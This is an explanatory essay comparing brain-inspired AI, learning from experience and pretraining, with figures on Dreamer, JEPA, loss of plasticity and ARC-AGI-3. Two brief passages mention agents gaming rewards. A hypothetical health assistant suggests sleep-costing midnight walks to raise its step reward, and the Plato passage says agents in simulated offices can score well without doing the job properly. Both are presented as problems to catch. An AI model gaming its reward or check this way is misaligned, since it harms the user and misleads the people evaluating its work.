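| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

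AXIOM beat both competitors in six games, by a wide margin in Gold and Hunt. It tied with the better of them in two and trailed both competitors in Cross and Drive, although Heins and colleagues write that it was at least on par in every game. With more practice, the competitors improved in the games where they had learned nothing, so AXIOM's advantage is that it learns faster. AXIOM scored higher without its information bonus, a form of curiosity, in eight of the ten games, though often by less than the variation between runs. Heins and colleagues explain that the bonus can draw the system towards situations that are informative but lower its score.

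VERSES (2025) announced in a press release that AXIOM learned 39 times faster than DreamerV3, in a benchmark that a third party had validated. The research paper reports a smaller speed advantage, with AXIOM taking between about a quarter and a half as long per step as DreamerV3, including planning. The validation report, which VERSES hosts, also found AXIOM ahead of DreamerV3 in most of the games, with rewards in line with the paper's. The results therefore held up when someone else ran the test, but the games suit a system designed for simple objects moving in simple ways. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered AXIOM's assumptions by hand, and that it would need to discover such assumptions itself before it could handle Atari or Minecraft.

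### Flourish and the wiring of real neurons

Monty and AXIOM depend on theories of what the brain computes, and those theories may be wrong. Flourish, a company founded in 2025, plans to study brain tissue directly. In a laboratory with electron microscopes, its researchers would examine cortical columns and look for what the founders call the brain's core algorithm. The founders are Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who played a key role in creating Internet Explorer, and Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that the company is valued at $2.5 billion and that Bezos, Amazon's founder, provided about a fifth of the $500 million.

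Flourish aims to build a system that runs on 20 to 50 watts, learns continuously and needs less training data. It expects a breakthrough within five years and wants to put a continuously learning model on consumer devices before then. In June 2026, Tech Times reported that the company had not yet shown a working system that matched its ambitions, and noted that the brain may not have a single core algorithm to find.

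The company says that one server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain to process information. But a card can process requests from many people at once, so the gap per answer is smaller. The brain's efficiency may also come more from its hardware than from its way of learning. Neurons store memories where they compute and are inactive most of the time, while conventional chips use a lot of energy moving numbers between memory and processor.

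Mapping is also far from the scale Flourish would need for a whole human brain. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* reports a complete wiring diagram of the fly's brain and nerve cord, after a ten-year partnership. The diagram contains more than 166,000 neurons, according to Januszewski and Jain in *5 amazing visuals*. A human brain has 86 billion, about half a million times as many. Mapping a single column is a more realistic goal, because a column is much smaller than a brain.

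A map of a brain's wiring does not by itself reveal a learning rule, because it shows which neurons connect at one moment, while a learning rule describes how connections change. Biologists have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of a worm's 302 neurons since 1986, but they could not work out from the diagram alone how the worm learns. A map can still narrow the possibilities. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, gave an artificial network the fly's wiring and trained the unknown connection strengths to detect motion. The trained network predicted the responses of many types of real neuron. This was a success for the study of flies, but it used AI's ordinary training method to fill in what the map lacked.

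### Which came first

People who argue for copying the brain often cite its past contributions to AI, but the history only partly supports them. An early relative of temporal-difference learning appears in the draughts program that Arthur Samuel described in 1959. Sutton also drew on psychologists' theories of animal learning. The match with dopamine came years later and gave neuroscientists a theory. Long-Ji Lin used replay in a learning program in 1992, two years before Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton published their well-known recordings of it in sleeping rats. Mnih and colleagues did call their version of replay biologically inspired, so the biology may have encouraged them to use it.

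Vision provides the best case for using the brain as a guide to machine learning. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in a cat's visual cortex that respond to edges in one small part of the scene, and other cells that respond to the same edge over a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in his 1980 neocognitron, and its descendants, convolutional networks, dominated computer vision for most of the 2010s.

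The transformer, the design behind language models, owes little to the brain, as Marblestone concedes. By 2020 many researchers had accepted what Sutton calls the bitter lesson, that general methods with more data and computing power work best in the end. Marblestone replies that engineers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have hardly explored which objectives to train systems on, and that they could learn most about these objectives from the brain. Copying the brain may well work, but its advocates disagree about what to copy. If Marblestone is right, Monty's designers, who want to replace the learning rule, and Flourish, which is searching for a new algorithm, are copying the wrong things.

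### Features and accidents

Some features of the brain exist because it is made of cells, has to fit through a birth canal, and evolved from a simpler brain. Copying those features would only add work, but nobody has a reliable way to identify them in advance.

Crows use tools and solve puzzles without the six-layered cortex of mammals, so the layers are probably not essential for these abilities. But in *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain*, Stacho and colleagues (2020) found repeating circuits in pigeons and owls that resemble cortical columns, so a repeating circuit might be essential.

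Another way is to remove a feature from a working system. Leadholm and colleagues defend Monty's tiny window by noting that people see sharply only in an area about the size of a fingernail at arm's length. When they gave Monty several windows whose learning modules shared results, it needed far fewer steps and was about as accurate. The narrow view is therefore a restriction that Monty can overcome, and there is no sign that it improves learning. Local learning, in which each connection changes using only nearby signals, is harder to judge. The brain may use it because it has no practical way to send every neuron its exact share of an error, as the standard training algorithm for neural networks does. But local changes also disturb old memories less, which helps any machine that keeps learning.

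Byrnes argues that intelligence does not require a fully working body. His example is the Irish writer Christopher Nolan, who had quadriplegia all his life and became an acclaimed author and poet. If some part of having a body or hormones does matter, Byrnes expects programmers to be able to simulate it. Nolan still had senses and people who responded to him, however, so his life is better evidence that intelligence can develop without the use of hands than that it can develop without interaction.

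### The embodied Turing test

In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring progress with an "embodied Turing test", which compares an artificial animal with a real one at what that animal does well. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. Turing's original test was based on conversation, which only humans can do. Zador and colleagues chose animals because most of what a brain does is older than language, and they argue that skills such as moving, finding food and coping with an unfamiliar place are the foundation of human intelligence. They want machines to match an animal's flexibility and low energy use as well as its skill. The group includes Hawkins, Marblestone and Yann LeCun, who would not all copy the same parts of the brain.

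A machine passes the test by building a good dam, regardless of whether it has columns, assessors or an ordinary transformer, so the test could show that copying the brain was unnecessary. But Zador and colleagues do not specify how good the dam must be or how much practice the artificial beaver may have, and a machine that imitated millions of recorded beavers might pass without learning much like a beaver. For the test to settle the argument for copying the brain, the machine would have to be limited to a young beaver's experience and energy supply, then moved to a river it had never seen.

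## The case for learning from experience at large scale

A simulator can give an artificial beaver a thousand lifetimes of practice at building dams. Some researchers think practice on this scale is the most promising way to build a capable machine. They want AI to learn by acting, but they don't mind if it never resembles a child or a brain. They disagree with each other about how much it should learn from rewards and how much from watching.

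### Silver and Sutton's argument

David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, and Richard Sutton developed temporal-difference learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI has already learned much of what it can from people. Developers have used up most of the text that could still improve a strong model, or soon will. Imitation is also limited, since no dataset contains a theorem that nobody has proved. Human ratings are limited too, because a rater who fails to see the merit of a new idea will train the model not to suggest it. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago, which might explain a physical problem by spirits. An agent that only repeats human thought could not get past such ideas by running experiments, as people did.

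Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a result that later systems have far surpassed. AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. It also contained a pretrained language model, as The Decoder notes, so its learning from experience built on human data. The argument that human data imposes a ceiling is stronger than the argument that it is running out. Silver and Sutton give no figures for how much text is left, and DeepSeek has since found 33 trillion tokens to train on.

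Silver and Sutton want agents to have a continuous stream of experience lasting months or years. For example, a health assistant would follow a user's sleep and exercise for months and learn which of its suggestions helped. Such long streams are difficult for reinforcement learning. If the assistant acts once a minute, a month contains 43,200 steps. With a discount factor of 0.999, a benefit a month away counts for $0.999^{43200} \approx 2 \times 10^{-19}$ of an immediate one, so the assistant would ignore it. With a factor of 0.99999, it counts for 65 percent, but the assistant then has to work out which of its 43,200 actions produced the benefit. Silver and Sutton expect to need new methods for estimating value over long streams and for planning in larger steps.

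The rewards would come from what happens in the world. Someone who eats a cake can report how it tastes, which an expert reading the recipe can only guess. Silver and Sutton call such a report a grounded reward, and they list heart rate, exam results, profit and energy use among many other possible sources. A neural network would combine these signals to suit the user's goal, and it would be corrected based on how satisfied the user is.

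Suppose the health assistant earns 1 point for every extra thousand steps a user walks. It finds that suggesting a midnight walk adds 2,000 steps, but the user loses an hour of sleep. When the user complains of tiredness, the network learns to subtract 3 points for each lost hour. The midnight walk now scores $2 - 3 = -1$, so the assistant stops suggesting it. The correction works because the user notices the harm while it is still small. Silver and Sutton accept that their method cannot guarantee perfect alignment.

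Grounded rewards are also much harder to obtain in some fields than in others. A proof checker can reliably check a proof almost instantly, and a developer can run thousands of copies. An assistant that tries to improve sleep has to wait a night for each result, and the result also depends on other things, such as the neighbours. To observe 100 million nights in a year, the assistant would need about 274,000 users. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that physical experience takes time, and suggest that this may limit how fast AI can improve itself. Their case is therefore strongest for mathematics and programming, and much more speculative for health or education.

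Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company that pursues these ideas. He restated them in WIRED in April 2026, according to rustj's *The Shape of the Ask*.

### Practice in simulated worlds

Silver and Sutton call the years of AlphaGo the era of simulation. Agents became superhuman at games with clear rules and scores, but could not transfer this ability to problems without them. DeepMind tried to broaden simulation with XLand, a 3D world where a program can generate a practically endless supply of landscapes and games. The games' goals combine simple conditions, such as having a purple sphere near a yellow cube while staying out of an opponent's sight.

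*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Open Ended Learning Team, 2021) reports that each agent in the final generation experienced 200 billion steps across 3.4 million tasks. At ten steps a second, that is more than 600 years of continuous play. After training, the agents could make a reasonable attempt at games that researchers had designed by hand and kept out of training, including hide and seek and capture the flag. When an agent did not know what to do, it often moved objects around until it reached its goal.

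XLand's successor, AdA, learned to work out unfamiliar rules quickly. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team (2023) added hidden rules to the world, such as one that turns two objects into a third when they touch. AdA gets several attempts at each task and remembers the earlier ones, so it can use an early attempt to find out which combinations work and a later one to exploit them. On a set of hand-designed tasks, it improved about as fast as human players, within minutes. But acquiring this ability took billions of training steps, and AdA's weights do not change during a task and its memory is emptied before the next one.

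An agent can learn from less real experience if it also practices on imagined experience. The Dreamer agents, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learn a world model from their own play and do most of their practice inside it. The model turns each image into a short description, then uses that description and an action to predict the next description and the reward. The agent practices on imagined sequences of about 15 steps and adjusts its policy to increase the predicted reward. It also plays the real game to collect new experience, which corrects the model.

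The third version found diamonds in Minecraft without any human examples. Hafner and colleagues first announced this result in 2023 and published it in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. The agent earned a point for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond, such as making an iron pickaxe. It played for 100 million steps, or about 58 days at the game's 20 steps per second, while a practised human can usually find a diamond in under an hour. The researchers also made blocks quicker to break, because an agent that acts at random rarely holds a button down for long.

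In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained the fourth version on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft. It then practised only in its world model and did not play the real game until they tested it. Using the picture on the screen and a simulated mouse and keyboard, it found a diamond in 0.7 percent of hour-long games. The rate is low, but finding a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

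Dreamer 4 learned by trial and error, but its world model had learned the consequences of actions entirely from recordings of people playing, so the agent would have trouble practising anything the recordings do not show. The Gemini agents that beat the Minecraft dragon in 2026 used human data differently. They could already program and needed only 27 hours in the game. In Minecraft, human data has replaced a great deal of experience, although reinforcement learning may well have helped make those agents good programmers.

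### Systems A, B and M

Dreamer's programmers decided in advance when it should learn its model and when it should practise. Dupoux and colleagues want a machine to make such decisions itself. They call learning from observation System A and learning from action System B. System M, for meta-control, would decide which to use and on what data. (The names are unrelated to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's System 1 and System 2, which refer to fast and slow thinking.) Dupoux and colleagues take ideas from children and animals but do not think a machine has to copy them.

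The machine that has to get a ball into a box shows how the two kinds of learning help each other. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels contains nearly 200,000 numbers. By watching balls roll, System A can learn to describe the picture with a few quantities, such as the ball's position and speed, so System B has far fewer situations to deal with. System A can also learn to predict where a push will send the ball. System B can then use these predictions to compare a hundred pushes and carry out only the best one. While the ball still misses the box nearly every time, System A's prediction errors can serve as a curiosity reward for System B.

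System B gives System A better data in return. It can point the camera at the ball, or roll the ball behind the box to see whether it comes out the other side. Even when it is only trying to score, its misses produce video of balls bouncing off the rim and a record of the push that caused each bounce. An ordinary collection of videos would contain few such bounces and no record of the pushes.

Imitation needs both systems. To imitate a person dropping the ball into the box, the machine has to translate what it saw into movements of its own arm, which has different joints. Dupoux and colleagues call this the retargeting problem. The machine can copy the result, using any movement that puts the ball in the box, or try to copy the gesture. Either way, it has to learn what its own movements do through play and what the person did by watching. For a complicated skill, it would probably have to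 alternate between watching and trying. Robot developers usually avoid the problem by having a person steer the robot remotely, which provides the right motor commands but takes human time for every new skill.

System M would monitor a few internal signals and open or close the connections between System A, System B and a memory of past episodes. It would not process images or motor commands itself. Some signals would measure how learning is going, such as uncertainty or a change in prediction error, and others would reflect the state of the body, such as low energy. Built-in detectors would respond to things like faces and looming objects, much as the steering subsystem does in Byrnes's theory.

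For example, if a person looks at the machine and points to the box, System M can turn the camera to the person and send the pictures to System A. If the machine is bad at predicting the effects of its own pushes, System M can let it play with the ball. When the battery runs low, System M can disconnect the camera and arm and replay the day's throws from memory, rather like a sleeping brain.

Dupoux and colleagues propose keeping System M's rules fixed for life. They admit that this may seem extreme, because people learn new ways of learning at school. They reply that a fixed system can produce such learning if its rules make it pay attention to teachers and language.

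A search that resembles evolution would find these rules, along with the starting state of Systems A and B. In slightly simplified form, the search is

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\, \mathcal{L}(A_0,\dots,A_K,\; B_0,\dots,B_K), \qquad (A_0, B_0, M) = \text{Init}(\phi), \qquad (A_{i+1}, B_{i+1}) = \text{Update}(M, A_i, B_i, \text{Env})$$

Here $\phi$ represents the genes, and Init builds a newborn machine from them. Update is one step of learning in the environment, Env, and changes $A$ and $B$ under the control of $M$. A lifetime of $K$ steps is the inner loop. The fitness function $\mathcal{L}$ scores the whole lifetime (lower is better), and the outer loop searches for the genes that produce the best scores. Engineers would design only the fitness function and the environments. AdA already has something like these two loops, with slow training outside and quick adaptation inside, but its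 designers chose the learning rule and the way tasks get harder.

The search would take an enormous amount of computation, because a whole life is a single data point for the outer loop. Dupoux and colleagues expect it to need millions of lives. Simulating a million lives of five years each would take five years with 10,000 simulators, each running a hundred times faster than real time. The researchers suggest starting in simple, predictable environments and gradually making them more varied. They also want to compare how many trials machines and people need to learn a new video game.

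Dupoux and colleagues call the design a blueprint and report no experiments with it. They think fully autonomous learning is probably decades away. But parts of System M already exist. Some reinforcement learning programs replay surprising experiences more often than ordinary ones. An engineer could therefore write a simple System M by hand, rather than evolve one, and test whether it beats a fixed training schedule.

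### LeCun's world models and AMI

Yann LeCun, one of the proposal's three authors, left Meta after 12 years to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI, in Paris. The company raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). LeCun calls the idea that larger language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete nonsense", as quoted in eWeek's *Yann LeCun, Meta’s Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup*.

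One of his reasons is the amount of data that children get from their eyes. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports his argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. In talks, LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about one byte a second. This gives

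$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^6 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes.}$$

At four bytes per token, DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens come to about $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ bytes, so the largest text collections now contain about as much data as a child takes in. A child's visual input is also much more repetitive than text, since one moment usually looks like the last.

LeCun has a better argument about what the data contains. He told MIT Technology Review that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours because the teenager already knows a lot about how the world behaves. In his slides, LeCun (2024) adds that any house cat can plan complex actions. He also told the magazine that language models cannot really plan because they have no world model. The Minecraft agents show that this last claim is too strong, at least when an agent can act by writing programs. The claim is more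 plausible for physical movement, where a robot has to predict how a cup will slip or tip over.

AMI is developing world models that predict in an abstract form and ignore details that nobody could predict. LeCun developed this approach at Meta under the name JEPA, for joint embedding predictive architecture. In a film of a ball rolling under a tree on a windy day, a model that predicts pixels has to guess where every leaf will be. A JEPA passes each frame $x_t$ through an encoder $f$, which turns it into a list of numbers $z_t$. A predictor $g$ then estimates the next list from the current one and the action $a_t$:

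$$z_t = f(x_t), \qquad \hat{z}_{t+1} = g(z_t, a_t), \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert_1$$

The loss is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted list and the actual one. If the encoder omits the leaves, the predictor doesn't have to predict them. But an encoder that produced the same list for every frame would also make prediction perfect, and its lists would be useless. Developers therefore have to train the encoder to keep the lists varied.

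To plan, a robot encodes a picture of the goal, such as a cup on a shelf, as a list of numbers. It then predicts the results of many sequences of actions and looks for the one whose final list is closest to the goal's. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2-AC, one of Meta's models, plans an action this way in about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a model that generates pixels. Even 16 seconds is a long delay before each movement of a robot arm.

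In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), also at Meta, tested what happens as such models grow. They trained models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. Prediction error fell smoothly as training used more computation, and the team could forecast the error of larger models from that of smaller ones. Models with lower error also planned better. When moving objects, only models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping, while smaller ones often dropped the objects. The larger models also did better at grasping, lifting and placing objects with a real robot arm.

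*RoboJEPA* is good evidence for predicting in an abstract space. It is weaker evidence for learning through interaction, because the models trained on recordings of robots that people or other programs had controlled and did not learn from their own successes and failures. The results also suggest that LeCun's approach benefits from scale much as language models do.

AMI is at an earlier stage. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, said it was in a "research and building phase" and did not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs* reports that the company does not expect to sell a product for around five years, and that its first partner is Nabla, which makes software for doctors.

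*Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) describes an October study by LeCun and Randall Balestriero, which reports that a small, well-trained model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. Tech Times also mentions May preprints from LeCun's circle that supported the theory behind JEPA but found current models brittle. AMI's money and staff reflect confidence in the idea, but most of the evidence for it still comes from work at Meta.

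### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

All of these agents stop learning when their developers stop training them. If the developers let them continue, two problems would hinder their learning. One is catastrophic forgetting, which happens because different skills share the same weights.

A model with only two weights can show how learning something new damages what was learned before. Suppose it computes $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and both weights are 0.5, so it correctly answers 1 when both inputs are 1. It then has to learn to answer 0 when only $x_1$ is 1. Training reduces $w_1$ to 0 and leaves $w_2$ alone, because $x_2$ is 0. The new answer is correct, but the old one has fallen from 1 to 0.5. The weights 0 and 1 would give both correct answers, and the model would find them if it were trained on both examples together. This is why replaying old examples works, but an agent that learns for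 years would have to store and revisit more and more of them.

The other problem is loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, demonstrated it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) by training a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. The network got about 89 percent right on an early task but only 77 percent on the 2,000th, roughly the level of a simple linear model. Forgetting cannot explain the decline, because they tested the network only on the pair it had just been trained on. Over time, many of its units had stopped responding to anything, and its weights had grown large. A simulated four-legged robot also got worse at adapting when the friction under its feet kept changing.

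Their remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few little-used units as training goes on. It keeps a running estimate of how useful each unit is:

$$u_i \leftarrow \lambda u_i + (1-\lambda)\,|h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

Here $h_i$ is the output of unit $i$, $w_{ik}$ are the weights from that unit to the next layer, and $\lambda$ is a number just below 1. A unit scores low if it is rarely active or if its outgoing weights are small. If a layer has 1,000 units and the replacement rate is one in 10,000 per update, the method replaces one unit every ten updates. The new unit has random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it does not change the network's outputs at first, and it has some time to become useful before it can be replaced. With this method, the network continued to learn well through thousands of tasks.

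Continual backpropagation does not prevent forgetting, and might make it worse. For example, a unit that recognises wasps will be inactive all winter, so its score will fall and the method may replace it before spring. Other remedies for loss of plasticity avoid this by leaving the units in place. In *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hojoon Lee and colleagues (2025) fix the length of each weight vector to stop it growing. Their agents kept improving without the periodic resets that some earlier agents needed.

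Recent work on forgetting gives some support to learning from experience. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that language models forget less when they learn a new task by reinforcement learning than when they imitate examples, even if they end up equally good at it. Many policies can solve a task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to what the model already does because it starts from the model's own attempts. Imitation can pull the model towards a style of answer quite unlike its own.

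*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld et al., 2026) applies this finding to cases where no reward is available. The method puts a demonstration in the model's prompt to get good answers, then trains the same model, without the demonstration, to match those answers on its own attempts. The model learned several skills one after another without getting worse at the earlier ones.

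Another option is to update only a small part of the model. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a large table of memory slots and updated only the slots especially relevant to new facts. The model learned the new facts as well as it did when they updated the whole model, but its score on an older set of questions fell by 11 percent instead of 89 percent.

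These tests covered a few skills or about a thousand facts, so they are much shorter than the streams that Silver and Sutton have in mind. An agent that learned for years would face forgetting and loss of plasticity together. Storage would also be a problem if every user's agent learned different things. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte, so a million personal copies would take up a million terabytes. Updating only a few memory slots would require much less storage, because the developer could store one shared model plus a small set of changes for each user.

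## The case for training on large datasets first

A model that already knows nearly everything it will need has little reason to keep learning after release, so forgetting and storing a million personal copies would be much smaller problems. According to Marblestone in Asterisk, many AI researchers believe that large enough language models might reach this point. They favour the standard order of pretraining first and practice afterwards. Developers built all the leading language models of 2026 this way, so this approach has the strongest record in the field.

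### The bitter lesson

Supporters of this method often cite Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that use a lot of computation are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin. Sutton explains that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, but researchers plan as though the amount they have were fixed, which makes building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. If the price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much computation after a decade. Waiting two years would then bring the same gain as hand-built knowledge that doubles a program's efficiency.

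One of Sutton's examples is chess, where many researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 mainly by searching through enormous numbers of moves. Sutton also argued that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, so programmers should stop building in simple ideas about space or objects and include only methods for discovering them. This argument counts against AXIOM, whose designers supplied its assumptions about objects by hand.

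The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that human ingenuity had moved to other parts of the work, such as network design. For example, people designed convolutional networks to recognize a cat in any corner of a picture without learning to do so separately for each position. Brooks also pointed out that people can learn from a handful of examples what a network learns from an enormous number.

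Language models seem to fit the bitter lesson well, since much of their progress has come from giving a fairly simple design more text and computation. Yet Sutton now argues, with David Silver, against relying on human text. That position fits the end of his essay, where he asked for agents that can discover as people do, rather than agents that contain what people have discovered. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

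Go provides the best precedent for this prediction. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. A year later its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself and beat the older program by 100 games to none.

However, a defender of pretraining can answer that a general method finds the model's knowledge in text, as the essay recommended, and people don't write it in by hand. Go is also unusually easy to learn from scratch. When two copies of an incompetent program play each other, one of them always wins, so every game provides feedback. By contrast, a program that types at random will never produce a working web browser, so it will never get feedback about which steps were right.

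### What evolution did for the infant

A newborn foal can usually stand within an hour or two, before it has had time to learn much, because evolution shaped its brain over hundreds of millions of years. Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain a model on text from the internet, which contains a record of what humans have found out. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has called pretraining "crappy evolution" for this reason. If he is right, a child's learning should be compared with what the model learns after pretraining, when it can pick up an invented word from a single use in a prompt.

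The analogy is loose as biology. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each of which can be one of four, so it holds at most

$$3.1 \times 10^9 \times 2 \text{ bits} = 6.2 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} \approx 775 \text{ megabytes.}$$

At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about 1,300 times as much space as the human genome. A baby therefore can't inherit anything like a pretrained model's store of facts. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck, and argues that the genome specifies the brain mostly through rules for wiring it.

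Marblestone, following Byrnes, thinks evolution's main contribution was a set of teaching signals. These include rewards for play and exploration, which have no immediate use to a young animal but build skills it will need later. In that case, pretraining gives a model knowledge that animals have to learn, without the drives that evolution gave them. Engineers can accept this and still use pretraining, because they need a good starting point, not necessarily the one a baby has.

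A related argument is that infancy is a form of pretraining. Human babies are helpless for much longer than foals, and the usual explanation is that they are born early, with immature brains, because their heads would otherwise be too big. Rhodri Cusack, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and Christine Charvet disputed this in *Helpless Infants Are Learning a Foundation Model* (2024). They compared stages of brain development across species and found that human newborns' brains were not especially immature. They propose that babies spend the helpless months learning a foundation model, meaning general representations that later make many skills quick to learn. AI developers use the same term for a large pretrained model.

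Even a helpless baby produces some of what it sees. In *Simulating Infant First-Person Sensorimotor Experience via Motion Retargeting from Babies to Humanoids*, López, Kanazawa and colleagues (2026) estimate what a baby sees and feels from an ordinary video. They copy the baby's movements onto real and simulated humanoid robots and record the robots' sensor data. In one case, they posed an iCub robot like a 25-week-old looking at its own hand. The hand filled most of the view, and the difference between the two eyes' images contained information about the hand's three-dimensional shape. The baby had produced this view by raising its hand, so it was already learning through interaction. Infancy is therefore evidence for learning general representations early, but weaker evidence for learning them from a fixed dataset.

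### Practice with a head start

Few people who favour pretraining think it is enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits that model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Models now practise in simulated offices, as well as on programming problems and, for SIMA 2, in video games. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Plato, a company that pays professionals to recreate their jobs as simulations, in fields such as accounting, customer support and healthcare administration. AI laboratories use these simulations to train agents by trial and error without touching real money or records. Plato checks both the result and how the agent reached it, to catch agents that score well without doing the job properly.

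Pretraining makes this practice feasible. Suppose a task takes ten steps, each with four choices and only one right answer, and the agent is rewarded only if it gets all ten right. If it chooses correctly with probability $p$ at each step, its chance of a reward is $p^{10}$.

| Chance of the right choice at each step | Chance of the reward | Average attempts per reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (random) | 0.00000095 | 1,048,576 |
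| 0.5 | 0.00098 | 1,024 |
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 9.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 2.9 |

If each attempt takes a minute, a random agent would take about two years to get its first reward, while an agent that gets each step right 80 percent of the time would take about nine minutes.

The agent cannot improve while it waits. A common form of reinforcement learning makes several attempts at the same task and compares each reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

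$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

A positive $A_i$ makes that attempt's choices more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If all eight attempts in a group fail, every $A_i$ is zero and nothing changes. If one succeeds, its $A_i$ is $1 - \tfrac{1}{8} = \tfrac{7}{8}$ and each of the others has $-\tfrac{1}{8}$. The 80 percent agent succeeds at least once in about 60 percent of groups, while the random agent does so in about one group in 131,000.

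Training on a large dataset first can also make a reward harder to reach. If the model has an 80% chance of choosing correctly at each of nine steps but only a one in ten million chance at the tenth, its chance of a reward is $0.8^9 \times 10^{-7} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-8}$, about 70 times lower than if it chose at random.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of AI reasoning, argues in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that current reasoning models can automate a field only if pretraining has covered it well and answers can be checked exactly. It says people can reason about things they know little about, and it designed its latest test to show this difference.

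### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. The player has to work out what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on the core knowledge that Spelke attributes to infants. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one that works as a tutorial.

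The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a good human player finishes a level in $h$ actions on a first attempt and the AI takes $a$, the AI scores

$$S = \Big(\min\big(1.15,\ h/a\big)\Big)^2.$$

An AI that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 scores 25 percent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more. This scoring rules out winning by brute force, and random play rarely succeeds either. A random player wins the first level of one game once in 355 tries, and the designers generally limited random success on a level to one in 10,000.

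The foundation reports that humans can solve every game. Ten people tried each one, and the designers kept only the games that at least two of them finished. In March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. The first level of a five-level game is worth a fifteenth of the total, so a model could get this score by finishing only the first level, as efficiently as a person, in about one game out of 13.

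Trial and error from scratch had done better in a preview competition the summer before. The winner, which scored 12.58 percent, was a small network that learned by reinforcement which actions changed the picture. But the competition allowed a lot of searching, with up to 96,000 steps for a single game in the final test, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). *Workspace Optimization* (2026) reports that people solve the games in a few hundred moves. According to that paper, a pretrained model's knowledge of video games makes it possible for the model to solve them in that few, but a wrong first guess about the goal can distort everything the model does next.

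Pretrained models overtook people within months. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, with year-end results from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

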